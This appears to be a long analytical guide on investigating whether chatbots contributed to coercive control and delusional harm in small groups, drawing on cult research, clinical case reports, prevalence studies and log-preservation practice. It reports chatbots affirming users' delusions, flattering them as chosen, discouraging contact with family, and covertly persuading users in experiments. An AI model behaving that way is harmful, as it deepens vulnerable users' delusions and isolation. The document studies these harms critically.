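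The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA) states that scores on the Group Psychological Abuse (GPA) Scale can "in no way" serve to classify groups, despite the published cut-offs. Saldaña and colleagues say the same of their scale, because one group can treat its members differently from place to place and over time. They do think a legal investigation would be justified if many former members of the same group reported continuous abuse. A group of six, however, may have only two former members, and if they were once married, their reports may not be independent.

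### The dispute over brainwashing

In *The process of brainwashing*, the psychologist Margaret Singer lists several names for the exploitative manipulation of one person by another, including brainwashing, thought reform and coercive persuasion. Many sociologists of religion reject the idea, whatever it is called, and their best-known evidence concerns the church that recruited Hassan.

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent years observing the Unification Church for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She followed up 1,017 people who had attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined for more than a week, and about 5% were still full-time members two years later. If the workshops had used an irresistible technique, most guests should have joined. Barker also found that the people who seemed most suggestible tended either not to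 join or to leave soon afterwards. She concluded that guests had made a choice, influenced by both the setting and their own hopes and values.

These numbers rule out a technique that works automatically on everyone, but they are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that brainwashing is a way of keeping members rather than recruiting them, and that it works by making leaving feel unbearable. A meditation teacher could share her chatbot with twelve students, lose ten of them within a month and still have complete control of the other two. Similarly, Heaven's Gate lost half or more of its members when its leaders imposed strict rules in 1976, but many of those who remained stayed for decades.

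The American Psychological Association (APA) had meanwhile asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. In May 1987 the APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility rejected the task force's report, saying it lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Rejecting the report therefore did not refute Singer's theory, though sceptics often cite the decision as the profession's verdict that brainwashing doesn't exist. Singer's supporters can't cite the report as settled science either. The dispute went on to affect whether courts would hear testimony about brainwashing.

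A more basic objection is that people can use the word "brainwashing" to explain away someone else's choice. Parents who dislike a son's new religion can say that he never really chose it, and then dismiss his protests as a result of the brainwashing. In the 1970s some families had their adult children abducted and "deprogrammed". Anyone who calls an adult user of a companion app brainwashed should have a good answer to this objection, because the user may simply like the app.

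Lalich argues that members of such a group keep their free will, but that it bends to the will of the group or leader. She sometimes goes further, concluding that a truly devoted member has no choices except those the group provides. This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with members who did leave. If leaving proves that they weren't truly devoted, then no departure could count against the theory. The milder version is easier to defend and check. An investigator can ask which options a member had, what she would have lost by taking each one, and who would have imposed those losses.

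Sceptics also distrust the witnesses. In the 1980s, some sociologists described the testimony of people who had been expelled, or whom professionals had talked into leaving, as "atrocity tales" that exaggerate what happened. Hassan, who left after his family brought in former members to deprogramme him, would be an obvious target for this criticism. Saldaña and colleagues responded by showing that scores in their sample did not depend on how people had left or on whether they had been in contact with cult-awareness organisations. This only partly answers the sceptics, because everyone in the sample already regarded their old group as controlling or abusive. If hindsight had made them all judge their groups more harshly to the same degree, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. Records made at the time would reveal it, and in one recent case the leader himself made such records.

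### The evidence against Lawrence Ray

In 2010 Lawrence Ray, who had recently left prison, moved into his daughter's student housing at Sarah Lawrence College. He presented himself to her housemates as a mentor who could help with their problems. Over the next decade, in the house and later in a Manhattan apartment, he took control of several of their lives. In 2022 a federal jury convicted him on all fifteen counts, including racketeering conspiracy, extortion, forced labour and sex trafficking. A judge sentenced him to 60 years in prison in January 2023.

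Ray interrogated his followers for hours, often late into the night, until they confessed to damaging his property or poisoning him. He recorded many of these sessions, then demanded repayment for the supposed damage. Some of the young people drained their parents' savings, and others did unpaid physical labour at a relative's house in North Carolina. One woman worked as a prostitute for about four years and handed over roughly $2.5 million.

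The case against Ray is so strong because the evidence links a demand to a penalty and then to an act that harmed the victim. On its own, a former student's testimony that she felt trapped might have been open to the "atrocity tale" objection. But the jury could also hear Ray on recordings and trace the money in financial records, and several witnesses described the same methods, so nobody had to decide whether the students were "brainwashed".

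The recordings can also mislead. A listener who doesn't know the background hears people calmly admitting to poisoning someone. A chat log in which a follower apologises for betraying the group may mislead in the same way, and Lifton's theme of the "cult of confession" is relevant when reading one.

Ray's lawyers argued that he sincerely believed the poisonings had happened, and perhaps he did. A deluded leader can still extort money, so his sincerity bears more on how much we blame him than on whether he controlled anyone. In small groups, the same person can be both a victim and an enforcer. Isabella Pollok, one of the original students, became Ray's assistant and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) presents a separate scale for abuse that members commit.

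### What a chatbot can do without a leader

A chatbot can easily make someone feel chosen. ChatGPT reportedly told Eugene Torres, an accountant who had been asking it about simulation theory, that he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake people up. Heaven's Gate similarly taught its members that each had received a "deposit" of higher knowledge earlier in life.

Chatbots can also disparage outsiders. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, ChatGPT suggested that a user named Torres abandon his friends and family. Futurism's *Bad Influence* describes a lawsuit over a young man named Shamblin, whose worried parents had asked for a welfare check. The suit alleges that ChatGPT called the check "violating" and encouraged him not to answer his parents' calls. Amanda Montell, who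 writes about the language of cults, compared the chatbot's declarations of love to the "love-bombing" that cult leaders use on recruits.

The comparison is fair for the language used, but Ray could also sit in the room while a student phoned home. A chatbot can only persuade, though it may do that well. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that a companion's intimate knowledge of its user, and the user's attachment to it, could make it more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot. This predicted effect has not yet been measured.

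Constant availability is a bad criterion for control, even though it is the biggest difference between chatbots and gurus. Micky Small told OPB that she was soon talking to her chatbot for upwards of 10 hours a day. Lucy Osler remarks in Nautilus that she carries Claude in her pocket, but not a cult tailored to agree with her. Yet the leaders of Heaven's Gate were usually absent, which Lalich thinks added to their mystique, and a crisis line is open all night without controlling its callers. Long hours expose a person to more of what the chatbot says, so the investigator still has to look at what it said.

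Other criteria can be met only if people besides the user are involved. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article, lists four features that distinguish coercive persuasion from ordinary training: attacks on a person's sense of self, an organised peer group, pressure to conform, and manipulation of the person's entire social environment. One user alone with a chatbot has no peer group, so by this definition the chatbot can't be practising coercive persuasion, however harmful it is. Most punishments and most ways of taking someone's money also require other people. A chatbot can give a user terrible advice, such as telling her to empty her savings account, but somebody else usually has to receive the money.

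Whether members can leave freely is the hardest criterion to apply. Closing an app is easier in practical terms than moving out of a shared apartment, though it can hurt a great deal. In a group, the chatbot may be easier to give up than the relationships around it, because a member who deletes it still has to face the friends or spouse who kept it.

| Sign | A chatbot alone | A leader or other members | Harmless look-alike |
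|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off outside contact | Can criticise relatives, but can't block a call | Can forbid visits, check phones and listen in | A member who was estranged before joining |
| Special status or mission | Offers it readily, often to everyone | Can confer rank and take it away | Religious conviction, or role-play |
| Doctrine beyond question | May insist, or may agree with the next doubt | Can demand assent and make people retract | Strong opinions that others may challenge |
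| Guilt and purity | Rare in a flattering persona, though instructions could add it | Can set standards that nobody meets | Ordinary religious or dietary discipline |
| Confession | Collects secrets, but has no group to expose them to | Can extract, record and use them | Therapy, or sharing in a support group |
| Private jargon | Produces it in quantity | Spreads and enforces it | Any hobby |
| Punishment | Can turn cold or insulting | Can take away sleep or housing, or use violence | A moderator removing a rude post |
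| Money and labour | Can encourage spending or overwork | Can collect wages and assign work | A subscription, or a gift without pressure |
| Barriers to leaving | Can plead, and the user may grieve | Can threaten the loss of home, family or income | Missing one's friends |

Private jargon is nearly useless as evidence of control, since it appears in every column. Guilt and public confession are usually poor evidence too, because the typical companion flatters its users, though that could change. In an openly speculative essay, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) imagines an influencer's AI persona that love-bombs a follower for hours and occasionally tries to break him. He points out that followers once waited months for a glimpse of their guru and could soon spend 24 hours a day with a copy.

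In a controlling group that uses a chatbot, the leader would write the rules, the members would enforce them, and the chatbot would carry on the many hours of conversation with members. Nobody has documented a case that combines all three, so this is an inference from what each can do separately. It suggests that if a custom chatbot tells a student she must confess her doubts, the investigator should find out whether anyone in the group learned what she confessed, and what they did with it.

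### Communities that only look controlling

Lonnie DiNello has what she calls a "beautiful little AI family", a set of ChatGPT characters who live with her in an imaginary whaling village. They have given her a new name, Starlight. They are available day or night and often tell her that they love her. She is estranged from much of her real family, but The Boston Globe (2025) connects the estrangement with what DiNello describes as an abusive upbringing, so the companions' presence in her life now doesn't show that they caused it. She also knows that they are AI. "Maybe that's just code," she says, adding that it is no less real to her. Someone using only a checklist might miss this context and be alarmed, particularly as Heaven's Gate also renamed its members and called itself a family.

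Many companion users have similar attachments and come to no visible harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on the psychological effects of companions as mixed, since some studies find less loneliness and others no measurable effect on emotional dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 72 of them (63.2%), most often treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, but observable harm in only 12 (10.5%). An investigator who treated every sign of reliance as a sign of harm would have raised a false alarm in at least 60 of the 72.

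Some of these records were very short, so they offer limited reassurance, and all of them show one person with one chatbot. The signs closest to isolation were rare. In five conversations the user described the chatbot as uniquely able to meet their needs, and in five the user expressed no need to talk to other people. Nguyen and colleagues also tried using language models to detect each behaviour automatically. The models missed every instance of users saying they had no need of others, so software that screens a group's logs might miss the messages an investigator most wants to find. The researchers removed 41 purely role-play transcripts before starting. An investigator should do the same to avoid mistaking a fantasy novel that a group is writing together for the group's actual beliefs and rules.

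A support group can show the same warning signs. CBS News reports that two online groups, one for people who have been through AI-fuelled delusions and one for their friends and relatives, have over 300 members between them. Members share intimate stories and a vocabulary that outsiders don't use (Small prefers "spirals" to "delusions"), and presumably many distrust chatbots. Such a group would differ from a controlling one in how it treats a member who goes back to ChatGPT, or who decides that her spiral was a real awakening after all. If she can say so and stay, or leave and lose only the group's company, the group isn't controlling her. The same test should apply to a community of enthusiastic companion users when a member says that the chatbot is only a program.

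When controlling groups are rare among those examined, false positives can outnumber correct identifications. None of Almendros and colleagues' 38 comparison participants scored above the cut-off, but with so few people the actual false positive rate could still be around 8%. Suppose 1,000 people who had left online companion communities filled in the scale, and 50 of them had been in a manipulative group. The scale would correctly flag about 46 of the 50. At a false positive rate of 8%, it would also flag 76 of the other 950, so most of those flagged would have come from harmless groups.

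In a single case, the clearest warning sign of a false positive is a file full of beliefs and odd phrases in which nobody gives an order, imposes a penalty or suffers for refusing. Another is an accusation that rests entirely on a relative who objected to the beliefs from the start. The relative may be right, but the investigator should then ask for messages showing that somebody stopped the member when she tried to visit home.

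Clearing a group too early is also a risk. Lifton observed that totalism tends to come and go, and that it can return after long periods of moderation. A month of friendly messages is poor evidence that a group is harmless if nobody tried to leave or disagree in that time.

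## Establishing that members were harmed and that chatbot use was a cause

Control and serious harm can each occur in a group without the other, so harm needs its own evidence before anyone asks whether the chatbot contributed to it. Clinicians have worked on establishing both harm and the chatbot's role in it, but almost always with one patient at a time.

### Each member's condition before, during and after

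Harm can include social and financial losses as well as psychosis. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, about harm they linked to chatbots. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of them. Social isolation appeared in 57% of the reports, the breakdown of a relationship in 33% and job loss in 17%. Four described a suicide. These percentages apply only to people who came forward, but they indicate what to look for. A payslip or bank statement can establish some of these losses. Isolation is harder to establish because the investigator needs to know how often the person saw friends beforehand.

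The answers also depend on who is asked. Of those writing about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those writing about someone else. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains much of the gap and means the overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness is likely too low. Even the clinicians, working in pairs, agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions. Medical notes, work records and messages from before the heavy chatbot use are much better evidence than later summaries.

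Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors also take a "technological history". It covers which chatbots the person used and for how long, whether they used them at night or named them, which decisions the chatbots influenced, and how the person coped without them. In a group, the investigator should also ask whether each member used the chatbot directly or only heard about its replies.

Other possible causes need checking early, partly because some are medical emergencies. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages went back three months, but her confusion and bizarre behaviour had begun only a week before she reached hospital, along with cold symptoms and total insomnia. She also had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. Infections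 can cause confusion and hallucinations, so her doctors ran extensive physical tests. Someone who looked only at the chat log might have missed an illness that needed urgent treatment.

Drug use can also precede the chatbot's influence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol before he became manic. ChatGPT then affirmed his "spiritual awakening". His doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but the case report lists it among several factors that affected his behaviour and engagement with treatment. A chatbot that did not start an illness can still cause part of the harm, for example by encouraging a patient to ignore medical advice.

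The investigator then compares the date of the first symptom with the date when heavy use began, which may be long after the person first opened the app. The man who thought he could protect Europe from American tariffs had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks until, three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. His family first noticed a change about a month after the upload, on a trip, when he was elated and unusually talkative. The upload preceded the symptoms they noticed, as it would if chatbot use were a cause, but uploading 200 pages of a diary might itself have been an early sign of mania. Device data, where they exist, are better evidence than recollections. His family thought he had slept less on the trip, but his smartwatch recorded roughly eight hours a night over the whole period.

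### Symptom, trigger or aggravating factor

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives three possible explanations for heavy chatbot use and psychosis occurring together, as López González reports. Heavy use may be a symptom of the illness. One of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbot use may instead trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make the illness start sooner or become more severe in someone who would have become ill anyway.

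| Explanation | Before heavy use | After use stops | After use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Sleeplessness, racing thoughts or odd beliefs have already appeared | The illness continues | Early signs of relapse come before the renewed use |
| Trigger | No signs of illness, and no other recent change that would explain one | The person recovers, ideally without other treatment | Symptoms return although sleep and medication have not changed |
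| Aggravating factor | An earlier illness or milder signs | The person improves, perhaps only partly | Relapse is faster or worse than before |

People rarely stop using a chatbot without anything else changing. They usually stop because they have gone into hospital, where they also get medication, regular sleep and other people's company. Delusions can outlast whatever started them, so a slow recovery doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. No doctor could ethically ask a recovered patient to resume heavy use as a test, so the evidence in the last column comes only from people who choose to resume.

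In a group, a member who gives up the chatbot may also leave the people who believed in it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* that in a typical *folie à deux*, separating the second person from the first is usually enough to cure the second. A follower who recovers after moving out might have recovered because she got away from the leader. Her recovery would be better evidence of whether the chatbot was a cause if she had moved out but kept using it, or deleted it but stayed.

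The UCSF team's own case shows how hard it is to separate the three explanations. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy".

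ChatGPT warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was not possible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours afterwards she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Doctors withheld her stimulant, reduced her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

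Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and had long conversations with it. The delusions came back three months after the first episode, after she had slept little because of air travel. She returned to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic and recovered within three days.

The relapse after she resumed using the chatbot is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because she was also taking the stimulant and losing sleep again, and no longer had the protection of the antipsychotic. The order of events also counts against the chatbot as a simple trigger, since her sleep loss began before the first conversation and she brought the idea of an AI brother to it. By the time of the relapse, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so GPT-4o's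 particular style was apparently not necessary for a second episode. But in the logs, the chatbot encouraged the delusion as it grew. Aggravation therefore seems the most likely of the three explanations, though nobody can say how much difference the chatbot made.

Chatbot use is a more plausible trigger in the case of the man with the stock-market delusion, because he had no history of mental illness and used no drugs apart from a little alcohol. But he was under strain. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses, he had a thesis to finish, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

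His recovery makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT was a cause, because his symptoms seemed to ease in hospital while he kept writing to it and it kept confirming his beliefs. That early improvement may have been partly an act. He later explained that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. He never took the antipsychotic that his doctors prescribed when he left, and three weeks later he was free of delusions.

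He is certain that none of this would have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree but concede that they can't know. He first contacted a journalist about it about six months after leaving hospital, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases. The article may have affected his memory of events, but it could not have changed the log, which one of his psychiatrists read in full.

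### How often it happens

Case reports can't show how common such episodes are. Researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences for 38 of these patients, 11 of whom had worsened delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

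Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this is not a rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search could find only use recorded in the notes, as in the Vanderbilt study. The 54,000 also include many people who may never have used a chatbot. And it's impossible to tell from a doctor's note whether the patient would have got worse without the chatbot.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt study, adds a comparison with patients whose chatbot use was neutral. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Chatbots may be most harmful early in an illness, or doctors may ask more questions about a first episode. Most of the first-episode patients had not been healthy before,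 since 24 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had a history of outpatient treatment. The researchers classified only three of the 28 as cases in which the chatbot set off symptoms in a previously healthy person.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. The estimate covers signs in messages, not their causes, and many people who are already psychotic use ChatGPT.

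OpenAI also warns of false positives. If its system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of its 0.07% figure. Bergson and colleagues classified 0.013% of patients as having AI psychosis and see their figure as converging with OpenAI's. But theirs covers patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers users in one week. OpenAI's figure matches the Danish 0.07% by coincidence, because those two figures aren't comparable either.

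Alexander instead asked readers of his blog to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 responded. They reported whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He assumed this covered about 150 people per respondent, or 623,400 in all. Respondents reported 77 cases, about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000.

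To check the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers came close to the known rates (1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels in the US). This mainly shows that people can count their acquaintances. A friend's delusion is harder to identify than a friend's name, because it may be hidden, or may look like AI psychosis only because the friend talks about AI.

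Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had major risk factors, such as drug use. Sixteen people had become eccentric without being clearly psychotic. The other six had become psychotic with no earlier risk factors that the respondent mentioned. Since six is a tenth of sixty, Alexander estimates the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate rests on six people whom he never examined and whose friends may not have known their histories. He offers both rates as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are reasonable as such.

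### What persuasion experiments can add

Unlike these counts, experiments compare chatbot users with similar people who did something else, because researchers assign people to groups at random. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

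This experiment is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot with a hidden slant gradually reshapes the beliefs of anyone who uses it for long enough. It is much weaker evidence about delusions, because its chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas the chatbots in the clinical cases mostly agreed with their users. Opinions about economic policy also matter less to most people than whether a dead brother can be reached. Finally, the experiment measured an average effect, which could be tiny even if the effect on a few people were catastrophic. If AI psychosis affects 1 person in 10,000 a year, a sample of 3,160 would probably contain no cases.

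The difference between the two results may still help with individual cases. The woman at UCSF asked about her brother directly, which is more like the open conversation than the covert arguments. Conversations about the belief itself probably matter more than total hours in the app for estimating a member's exposure.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories are somewhat closer to delusions than views on economic policy are. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. When researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the theory, belief rose substantially, so a chatbot can make ordinary people believe false things. But a later correction reversed the effect, so these participants had not acquired delusions, which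 by definition resist correction. The experiments are also more relevant to a leader's custom chatbot than to an ordinary one, because the chatbot was following instructions to promote the theory.

### From a risk to a probability

The experiments bear on general causation, which concerns whether something can cause a kind of harm at all. Specific causation concerns whether it caused the harm in a particular person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explain that epidemiology addresses the first. To get from one to the other, people often use the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among those who were not. The usual formula for the probability of causation (PC) is:

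PC = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people who rarely use chatbots develop a delusion in a year. If the relative risk for heavy users is 3, 30 in 100,000 of them will. Ten of those cases would be expected anyway and 20 are extra, so the probability that heavy use caused any one case is 20/30, or 67%. With a relative risk of 1.5, there would be 15 cases, of which 5 are extra, and the probability would be 33%. The probability passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, which can matter in civil courts.

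The formula assumes that the study has measured a causal effect. If lonely people both use chatbots more and are more prone to delusions, the relative risk will be too high, and so will the probability. The formula also gives everyone the same probability, so a heavy user who had slept well and one who had been awake for three days would both get 67%.

Even a perfect study can mislead, because the formula treats every case that would have happened anyway as one that the exposure did not cause. Suppose ten heavy users develop delusions in March but would have developed them in October without the chatbot. A study that compares them over the whole year with ten similar people who never used a chatbot would find ten cases in each group. The relative risk would be 1 and the probability of causation zero, even though the chatbot brought on every case seven months early.

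*Causal models in epidemiology* credits this objection to Sander Greenland and James Robins, who argued in 1988 that standard methods generally underestimate how many cases an exposure contributes to. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines their terms. An "excess case" would not have occurred during the study without the exposure, while an "etiologic case" is any case the exposure helped cause, including those it only made happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* makes the same point with two pairs of imaginary twins.

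The formula therefore gives at best a lower bound, and *Epidemiological evidence in law* points out that a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely. This matters particularly for chatbots, because Sarma's definition of aggravation includes falling ill sooner, and in most of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot was an amplifier.

There is currently no relative risk to put into the formula. The closest thing comes from Buck and Maheux's (2026) survey of young American adults, *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Among those who had used generative AI, 22% of people with elevated scores on a screening test for psychosis risk used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.56. Someone who put that ratio into the formula would get 61% and might conclude that heavy use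 probably caused the symptoms.

It would be a mistake to use Buck and Maheux's odds ratio to estimate the probability that heavy chatbot use caused a member's psychotic illness. An odds ratio is not a relative risk. In their data, 47% of the heaviest users had elevated scores, against 26% of the rest. That is a relative risk of about 1.8, which would put the probability at 45%, while using the odds ratio would put it above 50%. More importantly, Buck and Maheux measured chatbot use and symptoms at the same time, so the symptoms may have led to the heavy use. A high score on their risk measure also does not mean that someone has a psychotic illness.

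Other recent reviews have not found better evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, and those on AI psychosis propose possible links to delusions. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is fair if it refers to a measured effect across many patients, but a well-documented chat log can still make causation plausible in an individual case.

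To estimate a usable relative risk, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users who were well at the start. At Alexander's looser rate, a group of 100,000 people would have only about ten cases a year. Researchers would also have to decide what to compare heavy use with, because the size of an effect depends on the alternative, as Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Without ChatGPT, a sleepless user might have phoned a friend or spent the night on a conspiracy forum. Comparing ChatGPT with a chatbot that pushed back would answer a different question, closer to what the company could have changed.

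Höfler explains that the standard methods assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to anyone else, and that this assumption fails for contagious diseases. It could also fail for beliefs shared within a group. Suppose a heavy user becomes deluded and convinces three friends who rarely use the chatbot. A study of individuals would record one case among heavy users and three among light users, which would lower the relative risk even if none of the four would have become deluded without the chatbot.

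## Preserving the conversations and reading who led whom

Without a relative risk for chatbots, the best evidence about a particular group is usually what its members and the chatbot wrote. Some of it can disappear within a month, so an investigator should secure the records of every member, including those who seem unharmed, before trying to interpret them.

### What to secure, and from whom

| Record | Who has it | How its absence can mislead |
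|---|---|---|
| Every member's full chat history | Each member | The one member who kept her logs looks like the only one the chatbot influenced |
| Deleted and temporary chats | The company, for a short time | A belief seems to come from whichever chat survived |
| Stored memories and custom instructions (a user's standing requests for all chats) | Each member's account | The chatbot seems to volunteer a persona that the user asked for |
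| A custom chatbot's instructions and files | Its maker | A leader's words look like the model's |
| Model version and dates | Some exports, and the company | The investigator blames or tests the wrong model |
| The company's hidden instructions | The company | A product decision looks like a tendency of the model |
| Safety flags | The company | Nobody can tell what the company's systems noticed |
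| The group's own messages | Every member | Beliefs that members gave each other look like the chatbot's work |

ChatGPT users can download their conversations and other account data, but the download cannot restore chats they have already deleted, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Deleted chats disappear from view immediately, and OpenAI erases them from its systems within 30 days unless a legal or de-identification exception applies. Deleting the whole account has the same effect. Files uploaded to a custom chatbot remain until its maker deletes the chatbot, and OpenAI then erases them within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A leader who hears about an investigation could therefore quickly delete the most important evidence, leaving at most a month to ask OpenAI to preserve it.

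Temporary chats are easier to overlook because they never appear in the user's history. If a member had her most troubling conversations in them, her export would look complete and harmless. These chats can still draw on existing memories and custom instructions, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, an export also lists the conversations that a member shared by link. The list gives each conversation's title but not its recipients, so the investigator still needs the group's own messages to find out who received the link and how they reacted.

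Only the company can supply its hidden instructions and safety flags. OpenAI has described plans for automated systems that detect safety problems and pass only the most serious cases to human reviewers. It also plans encryption that would stop even OpenAI from reading users' messages. The company might then have a flag without the conversation, and only the members would have copies. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a conversation was safe, since automated systems miss some problems.

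The investigator should record which app each member used and its settings, as well as the model, because the model's name alone doesn't identify the product. People have their conversations in chat apps, but researchers almost never run their tests there, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the apps with the direct access that programmers use.

Even a complete export can mislead someone who reads only what was on the screen. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they analysed the chat histories of 19 people for their preprint, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They explain that ChatGPT exports each conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user edits an earlier message or asks for a different reply.

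Suppose a user rejects four sceptical replies and keeps the fifth, which calls him a prophet. The final thread would show only the fifth reply, but the tree would also include the four he rejected, revealing that he kept asking until the chatbot called him a prophet. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, which is reasonable for statistics, but an investigator should keep them all. The tree can also include entries that the user never saw but that may have influenced the replies. A PDF of the same conversation lacks even the message times.

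### When only excerpts survive

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed a woman and then himself. Her family is suing OpenAI and has recovered only some of his ChatGPT conversations, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*. The family alleges that the company is withholding the rest, and believes the recent chats may show how the chatbot fuelled his paranoia. The recovered chats can show what the chatbot told him in those conversations, but without the rest, readers can't tell how typical they were or what came between them.

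*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually direct measure of how much selecting excerpts can exaggerate the rate of a behaviour. It uses 589 excerpts, mostly of about twenty messages, from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Reviewers chose the excerpts for showing particular kinds of behaviour, most of them harmful. Delusional behaviour appeared 86.2% of the time in the original replies, but 50.3% of the time when GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again.

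Moore and colleagues expected a large drop because they had picked harmful conversations. Some of the drop may have other causes, since other models wrote part of the original text and the new replies lacked the users' stored memories. Even so, if someone keeps only the worst examples, a model that produces a harmful reply half the time can look as though it almost always does. The excerpt still proves that this user received this reply, and one reply may be enough for a causal argument.

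A company's lawyers could also build a convincing case by choosing excerpts from the same logs. In the 19 chat histories, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred to outside help in 56.4% of the cases where someone expressed suicidal thoughts.

Excerpts also omit earlier messages that can affect a chatbot's reply. In *DelusionEval*, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A short excerpt might therefore make a dangerous reply look like a sudden malfunction when the chatbot's replies had been getting worse over a long conversation.

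### Reading a log that is too long to read

The most prolific of the 19 participants supplied 121,415 messages. Reading them once, at twenty seconds each, would take about 675 hours, or seventeen working weeks. A group of six might produce several logs of that size.

Moore and colleagues used a language model to do most of the reading. They recruited people who felt that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, the support group whose reports Morrin's team analysed. The 19 chat histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

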